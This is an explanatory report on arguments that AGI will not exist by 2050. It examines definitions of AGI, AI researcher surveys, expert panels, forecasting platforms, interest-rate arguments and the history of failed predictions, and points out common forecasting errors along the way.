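# Arguments Against AGI by 2050 and the Forecasting Errors They Often Contain

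## What does “AGI by 2050” mean, and what does a sceptic deny?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human work at least as well as people do it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large AI companies are trying to build it, and forecasters disagree by decades about when anyone will succeed. Some people think AGI will not exist by about 2050. Some of them think a basic idea is still missing, or that chips and electricity will run short. Others point to the poor record of past predictions, or to the difficulty of automating jobs such as plumbing and nursing, and a few think no machine could ever reach AGI. Some people in the industry, however, have said since September 2026 that AGI is already here.

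People who say "no AGI by 2050" can mean quite different things by it, so anyone weighing those reasons first has to specify the claim.

### Which AGI?

There is no generally agreed definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that a survey some two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, the team and its critics largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

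The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two conditions, breadth (many kinds of work) and autonomy (no human directing each step). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition, with human-level performance as the threshold.

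Surveys of AI researchers mostly use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The largest, by Katja Grace and colleagues, defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Requiring machines to do every task, and to do it more cheaply, makes this far harder to reach than the Charter's AGI. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so a date for HLMI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

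Grace and colleagues also asked when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could carry out every occupation. This definition does not require machines to be deployed in the economy, although Sarma and colleagues say it does in a review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers then checked. Because occupations are made up of tasks, HLMI and full automation should in theory arrive at about the same time, but the surveyed researchers' median dates in 2023 were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

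Unlike AGI, whether an AI counts as transformative depends on its effects. Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A very useful AI that fell short of AGI might qualify, while an AGI that nobody used would not.

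### One system, several answers

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a researcher and long-time critic of such claims, complained in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) that Huang had offered no definition, and said that Astra meets one or two of the ten conditions in Marcus's own definition.

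Whether Astra is AGI under the Charter's definition depends on what most economically valuable work is like. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business workflows. Someone who thinks most of that work is like FrontierMath will say Astra qualifies, but people who have done office work will probably think it is more like AutomationBench and disagree.

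The Remote Labor Index is a more direct check. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system passed on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%. Astra would likely do better, since it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench against Fable 5's 17.4%. The projects also lean towards 3D models, video and audio, where an AI has to operate professional graphical software, a known weak spot. Even allowing for both, 15.8% is a long way from "most".

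ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only its written notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning. With that software, it needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. That is human parity by the foundation's own measure of learning efficiency, but ARC Prize writes "we are not claiming that it is AGI" because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

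Astra is not HLMI. It has no body, so it cannot do "every task", and it does not work "more cheaply" than people even on some tasks it does very well. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid its human players at most about $18 per game, including the bonus, so Astra would match the human price only if the test had more than a thousand games, and it has far fewer. Astra also falls short of full automation of labour for the same reasons, and it is not transformative AI because no economy has sped up tenfold.

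Other definitions fall in between. Google DeepMind ranks systems by the share of skilled people they outperform across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reports that the 2025 update of that scheme rated current systems as "emerging" AGI, not yet "competent". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the largest gaps.

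Without an agreed definition of AGI, a believer can weaken the term until an existing model meets it, and a sceptic can strengthen it each time one does. From here on, AGI means AI that does most or all human work at least as well as people. Where a forecaster uses another definition, this report gives it.

What AI can do in December 2026 is very uneven. Astra improved a bound in number theory, showing that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, down from 240. OpenAI reports that Astra can also find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the testing organisation METR, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. But models do less well at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026)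 gave the two leading public models and four others real tasks from her employer, the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models also still guess when they do not know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the rate at which Astra does this, called its hallucination rate, at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages much shorter tasks in real company work than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. His explanation, which is plausible, is that test-makers favour tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, so benchmark scores overstate how well AI does everyday work.

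### Existing, in use, changing society

People who share a definition of AGI can still mean different things by the date it arrives. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. A capability exists when some system first has it, most likely inside the company that built it, and outsiders may have trouble confirming this. Deployment comes when people build the capability into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects show up at scale in productivity, jobs or national security.

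The gaps between these can be long. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, though software spreads faster than wiring, and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout. Computer scientists tend to forecast when AGI will exist, while economists tend to forecast when it will transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The two seem to disagree but may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

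AGI can't remake the economy before it exists, so the chance that it has done so by 2050 can't be higher than the chance that it exists by then. This makes "the economy of 2050 will look fairly familiar" easier to defend than "AGI will not exist by 2050", but many people who defend the first claim think they have shown the second. This report is concerned with sceptics who deny that AGI will exist by 2050.

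### Timelines, medians and calibration

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a useful one gives a probability for each date. For example, a forecaster might give 10% by 2030, 30% by 2040, 45% by 2050 and 60% by 2070. These probabilities can't fall over time, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. The median is the year in which the probability reaches 50%, here in the 2050s or 2060s. It is a mistake to read the median as the year the forecaster thinks AGI will arrive. This forecaster would be recorded as expecting AGI after 2050, despite giving it a 45% chance of arriving by then. A forecaster whose probabilities never reach 50% has no median. A group's median is the middle answer, and the other answers may be spread over a century.

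*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a real example, forecasting a quantity instead of a date. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of software task, timed by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 the record was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March METR's estimate for a new model was already around 12 hours (with a wide margin of error, from 5.3 to 66 hours), and she wrote that her forecasts felt much too conservative. If she had published only the median, readers could not have judged later how large any miss was relative to her uncertainty.

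A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. One can check this only with many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and AGI is a single event that, on most definitions, has not happened yet. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record on AGI itself. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus are well calibrated on questions that have closed, but that doesn't guarantee they will be well calibrated on an unprecedented event decades away.

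A single outcome can still count against a forecast, and it counts more the more confident the forecast was. If AGI arrives in 2045, someone who gave it a 20% chance by 2050 was somewhat off, while someone who gave it 1% was either very unlucky or badly wrong, and most people would assume the latter. A very low probability therefore needs much better evidence than a fairly low one.

### Doubting 2030 and doubting 2050

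Sceptics make three claims that often get lumped together: AGI will not arrive by 2030, it probably will not arrive by 2050 (a chance below 50%), and it almost certainly will not arrive by 2050 (below 5%, say). Support for the first claim is fairly easy to find, but it does not by itself extend to the other two, because 20 of the 24 years left until the end of 2050 come after 2030.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and, if it has not yet come, a 1% chance in each later year. The chance by the end of 2050 is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.99²⁰, or about 22%. With 3% a year it is 48%, and if the yearly chance is slightly higher, the person can no longer say "probably not". To say "almost certainly not", they would have to cut the 2030 figure to about 1% and then hold the yearly chance at 0.2% for twenty years. That may be right, but an argument about today's models will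 not establish it.

Hong's finding, for example, is decent evidence against AGI in the next year or two but weak evidence about 2050. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent paragraph. Astra came seven years later, and more than three times as long remains until the end of 2050. This shows that we can infer little about AI in the middle of the century from what it can't do yet, though it doesn't show that AGI will come.

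A better argument links the two dates. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, points out that the growth in computing power behind recent progress probably cannot continue past about 2030, because a $1 trillion computing cluster is near the limit of what the US economy could sustain. She reasons that if 2030 passes without AGI, the yearly chance starts to fall. She may well be right, but it matters how far it falls. The 1% a year in the calculation above may already be a steep drop from the late 2020s, and it still leaves a chance of more than one in five.

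If 2030 passes without AGI, that also shouldn't change people's forecasts much on its own. The hypothetical forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 45% chance by 2050. If it hasn't arrived by 2030 and she learns nothing else, her probability for 2050 falls to 35/90, or about 39%.

### Strong and careless versions

Most arguments against AGI by 2050 circulate in better and worse forms. Below, the "strong version" of an argument is its best-supported form, and the "careless version" is the same argument with a forecasting error in it. Hastings-Woodhouse's point about computing power is close to a strong version. The careless version is "The money for chips runs out in 2030, so AGI isn't coming", which treats a lower yearly chance of AGI as no chance. Refuting the careless version does not refute the strong one.

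Believers make careless arguments too, such as "Astra got 99.9% on a test with AGI in its name, so AGI is here." When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

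## What do researchers, forecasters and markets expect?

A common argument against AGI by 2050 is that experts don't expect it for decades. Appealing to experts is reasonable, since people who build AI or have a good forecasting record presumably know something about when AGI will arrive. But their answers range from "it is already here" to the next century, and much of that spread comes from how the question was worded and who replied.

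### Surveys of AI researchers

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Müller and Bostrom (2016) reprint those votes in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* beside their own survey from 2012 and 2013, which 170 of 549 people answered. They surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, using a looser definition that covers most professions rather than every task. The groups' median dates for a 50% chance were between 2040 and 2050. The median date for a 90% chance was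 2075 across all respondents.

The largest series of surveys comes from the research group AI Impacts, which began it in 2016. In October 2023 the group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports a 10% chance of HLMI, in the stricter sense that covers every task, by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The journal article came out in October 2025, so its forecasts may look two years more recent than they are.

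According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts collected answers for a newer round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, whose combined forecast now gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042.

| Fieldwork | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
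|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in one year and another five in the next. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which probably explains much of the first shift. Even the 2024 respondents answered 21 months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so what the same population thinks now is unknown.

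### Two questions, decades apart

In theory, HLMI and full automation should arrive at about the same time, yet in every round in the table the forecast for full automation is at least half a century later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to two differences in the questions.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". The 2047 date therefore leaves out wars, bans and economic collapse, and someone who thinks these are likely would expect HLMI later. Before answering the full-automation question, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated and estimated a date for that too. Thinking about the hardest job to automate first probably leads people to give a later date for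 all jobs.

Both 2047 and 2116 can be defended. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may correct people's habit of forgetting such jobs, which would make 2116 the more considered date. It may also make people focus too much on that one example. I lean towards trusting neither date much, and 2116 less, because the full-automation date moved 48 years between two surveys a year apart. The two dates can't both be right, so a sceptic who quotes 2116 has to explain what is wrong with 2047.

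A smaller change in wording matters more for 2050. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed probabilities and asked for years ("when will the chance be 50%?"). They gave the other half fixed years and asked for probabilities ("what is the chance in 20 years?"). Counting from 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, and the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057. So whether the survey shows that AI researchers expect HLMI before 2050 depends on which version of the question they were asked.

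Survey results also depend on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves. "50% by 2047" means that the average probability reaches 50% in that year, which is different from the median respondent's 50% date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Müller and Bostrom's data suggest how much such choices can matter. Their overall median 50% date was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people chose years in the far future and nobody could choose a year in the past. Both numbers leave out the 4% who ticked "never".

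### Who replies

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that these response rates are normal for a survey of this size and that the group worked to limit bias. For example, it paid respondents, and its invitation said only that the topic was the future of AI progress. The group also compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied less often and expected HLMI sooner, so a perfectly balanced sample would give a slightly earlier date. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Grace treats the dates as rough estimates.

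The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, invites anyone to forecast the coming year's AI progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median HLMI date of 2030 among those who forecast 2025, which is 12 years earlier than the date from the latest AI Impacts respondents, who answered at roughly the same time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the AI Futures Project's forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, and reports that 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040. Part of the difference is definition, since the AI Futures Project's HLMI covers only cognitive tasks. The rest probably comes from who chose to take part.

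### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so changes in its results are less likely to come from changes in who responds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Another 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

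The eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, had questions about AGI itself. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that passes two tests:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
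- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year, on the same assumption, was 2047. The institute's summary has no AGI date for the public, but the public expected AI to do eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability in 2037, later than experts (2030) and superforecasters (2028).

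In an otherwise careful comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) quotes the 2050 date without the 80%. Combining the two gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians is not exactly the median of the product. The 2050 date is also for an agreement that AGI has arrived. People were still arguing about whether Astra is AGI months after its release, so the system itself could come some years before the vote. Even so, I think 40% by 2050 is the best number a sceptic can take from any of these surveys, because it is recent, comes from a chosen panel, and puts the odds slightly against AGI by 2050 without special pleading.

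The institute initially misreported the results of an earlier LEAP question, which described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It said the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. The question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid" despite giving it no chance. The blogger titotal published a full account of the problem, and the institute corrected its report. One critic also objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, which left sceptics without a suitable option, though a funder of the project replied that most of it looked close to what AI could already do in 2025.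 The AGI question from 2026 avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

The panel's experts disagree mainly within professions, rather than between groups such as economists and people from industry. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared the expert groups pair by pair on each question, it found significant differences in only 32 of 408 cases, about what chance would produce. In Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous problems in mathematics. But the institute reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

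### Forecasting platforms and company leaders

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public. Sarma and colleagues report that its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded a Metaculus forecast of September 2032, based on some 1,800 forecasters.

Metaculus defines AGI by a list of concrete achievements so that the question can be settled, and Sarma and colleagues think this sets a lower bar than most definitions do. Its forecasters are also self-selected. A sceptic can add that a group whose median moved 37 years in six years can't have known much in 2020 and may not know much now. I think that is right, but if the 2033 date is unreliable, AGI could come earlier as well as later. The group's forecast moved earlier, as the researchers' did, though individuals sometimes move theirs later. Daniel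 Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026).

The leaders of AI companies give the earliest dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, and a year later he said that models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields were one to two years away. Sam Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected something he could reasonably call AGI in five to ten years, possibly closer to five, which means roughly 2030 to 2035.

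AI company leaders have a financial interest in optimism, but they also see systems that outsiders don't. Todd (2026) estimates in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their forecasts for the past 18 months were only slightly too fast, while superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Their honesty matters less for the 2050 question than it seems to, because Hassabis's forecast could be 15 years too early and AGI would still arrive by 2050.

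Some predictions can't be checked because they don't define their terms. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of forecasts with "AGI 2027" but, as Lee complains, doesn't define AGI.

### Doubting today's methods

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, published a survey of 475 researchers. Voss reports that 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is good evidence that most researchers in the field thought something else was needed, but it is easy to misread as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

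The statement has no date in it. A forecast for 2050 also requires an estimate of the chance that someone finds another method in time. Suppose a researcher gives scaling a 15% chance of being enough by 2050 and, if it isn't, gives other methods a 50% chance of reaching AGI by then. Her total is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5, or about 58%. If she lowers the second figure to 20%, her total drops to 32%, but she would be among the 76% in either case.

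Some researchers combine these views. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 authors of AI papers, which the news site Cybernews conducted in early October 2026. Two thirds thought AGI already existed (22%) or expected it within two years (24%) or in three to five (19%). But 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, so at least 19 people must think both that a discovery is needed (or was needed) and that AGI is at most five years off. The sample is small, and it is hard to know whom it represents, but the poll shows that the AAAI answer does not commit anyone to a late date.

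Müller and Bostrom had found something similar a decade earlier. When they asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, about a third of respondents chose methods "currently completely unknown". Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

### Bonds and data centres

Investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. On this basis, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, showed that markets did not expect transformative AI soon.

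People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many investors expected advanced AI to bring about either outcome, they would save less and borrow more, and real interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the effect of growth is r = ρ + θg, where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value to them. An expected yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. With growth at 30%, which some people expect from transformative AI, it is 31%. Long-term real rates in 2023 were only a percent or two.

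This argument is evidence against investors expecting explosive growth soon. But it is weak evidence about whether AGI will exist by 2050, because investors could expect AGI without explosive growth. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who asked 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 52 AI specialists and 401 members of the public about growth. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the AI specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

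An investor might agree with the economists and also think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2046. By the formula, growth of 4% instead of 2% would raise the real rate by two percentage points. That would affect a 30-year bond sold in 2026 only in its last ten years. The bond's yield is roughly the average of the rates expected over its life, so it should rise by 2 × 10/30 × 0.5, or about a third of a percentage point. Nobody could separate a rise that small from the effects of government borrowing and inflation, so bond prices can't show whether investors hold this view or think AGI is impossible.

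Company spending seems to point the other way, but it is also poor evidence about AGI by 2050. Sarma and colleagues treat it as an implicit forecast, noting that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta planned to invest more than $300 billion in 2025, far more than in any earlier AI boom. They also give reasons for caution. The biggest spenders are often the ones making the boldest claims about AGI, so their spending and their claims are not independent. A company may also spend because it fears falling behind a rival, regardless of when it expects AGI. And data centres can pay for themselves by running AI that is useful but well short of AGI.

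### What a sceptic can claim

Arguments from expert opinion are careless when they present one number as the expert view. For example, ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) lists "50% probability of AGI between 2040–2050" in a table row called "Academic Researcher Consensus". A 50% date is the point at which experts, taken together, think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, so it doesn't show a consensus.

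The other problem is that people quote outdated forecasts. A commenter under Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* cited two surveys as proof that experts are far more conservative than company bosses. Researchers gave 2116 for the automation of all jobs, and superforecasters gave 2081 for AGI. The 2116 figure is from 2023, comes from the survey question that produced the latest dates, and has since fallen to 2098. The 2081 figure comes from a 2022 tournament, and the superforecasters on the LEAP panel now say 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. Voss's article about Kokotajlo appeared in October 2026, nine months after Kokotajlo had changed his mind. People who expect AGI soon are no more careful when they quote Metaculus's 2033 forecast without its definition of AGI.

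The strong version of the argument is more modest. Well-informed people disagree a great deal, even within one profession, and a panel questioned in 2026 gave only about a 40% chance that AGI would be generally recognized by 2050. These views support "probably not by 2050" but not "almost certainly not." Even on the question of full automation, which produced the latest dates, researchers in 2023 gave a 10% chance by 2037.

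## What do past predictions of breakthroughs say about this one?

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, and every predicted date that has passed was too early. This record supports a much weaker conclusion than the one many sceptics draw from it, which is that today's dates are too early as well.

### The missed dates

In 1950 Alan Turing guessed that by 2000 computers would pass his test, a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from person, about 30% of the time. Herbert Simon, who co-wrote some of the first AI programs, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he said that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", which amounts to AGI by 1985. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list, also includes a 1967 remark by Marvin Minsky, another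 founder of the field, that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

These statements all come from the field's first two decades. Muehlhauser (2016) studied the history for the funder Open Philanthropy in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, and Karnofsky summarizes Muehlhauser's findings in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and later writers commonly exaggerate how optimistic researchers were even then. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The excitement of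 the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task. The familiar complaint that AI researchers have promised AGI every decade since the 1950s is therefore inaccurate.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study past AI predictions as a whole. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction was a range. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Fifteen of the dates had already passed, and they had been set about as far ahead as the others. The data did not support the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive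 just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy the researchers could estimate, only 12 chose a year within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable dates, and people still quote this finding. It was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column of the spreadsheet. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a date, and the label "expert authority" meant roughly that the date rested on an expert's unexplained judgment. The same person could therefore count as an expert on one occasion and a non-expert on another, as Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks both did. Sotala agreed that this was probably what had happened. Armstrong then sorted the predictors by occupation, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful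 about when strong AI will arrive?* gives the percentages:

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions differ. People who work on AGI predict early dates, perhaps because people who already think AGI is near choose to work on it. Other AI researchers' predictions vary widely.

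Public predictions also tend to be more optimistic than researchers' private ones. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 63 people in computing, and most rightly did not expect human-level AI within the next forty years. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to have counted the whole survey as one prediction, although AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that it covered more people than all the database's other entries before 2005.

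Lists of failed AGI dates are also biased, because until AGI exists they can include only predictions that were too early, however wrong the pessimistic ones may be. A prediction of AGI in 1985 could be proven wrong by 1986, but a prediction of 2150 cannot be proven too late before AGI arrives.

### Fusion, flight and Go

Only technologies that have arrived can show that pessimists were wrong, but sceptics usually cite fusion power, which hasn't. Homi Bhabha, who chaired the United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, predicted that scientists would find a way to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no power station runs on fusion yet.

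Fusion is a fair comparison for AGI in some ways, because scientists have seriously pursued it for about seventy years and few physicists doubt that it is possible. But the predicted dates for fusion depended on funding. In 1976 the US agency in charge of energy research drew up several fusion programmes with different budgets, and warned that under the slowest one a practical reactor might never be built. Spending later fell below even that programme's budget. AI companies, by contrast, have raised their investment to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

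Experts have also underestimated how soon breakthroughs would come. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the first reactor ran. Armstrong and Sotala quote a Boeing engineer who thought nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the Boeing 247, which carried ten people. In 1997, after a computer had beaten the world chess champion, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might take a hundred years to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

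Anyone can find stories like these on either side, but they are weak evidence of how often experts err in each direction. Measuring that requires gathering forecasts before the outcomes are known, then checking which came true.

### How good are long-range forecasts?

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's 2002 panel judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high".

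These results look encouraging for people who forecast computing decades ahead, but they may not mean much. Muehlhauser, who had gone back to Kahn and Wiener's list in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), searched for more studies of this kind and even commissioned one. His review, Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), concludes that it is hard to learn much from any of them:

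- Many forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without explaining what would count as one.
- Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, so nobody can check their calibration.
- There is usually nothing to compare a hit rate with. Someone who forecasts only easy things will score well.

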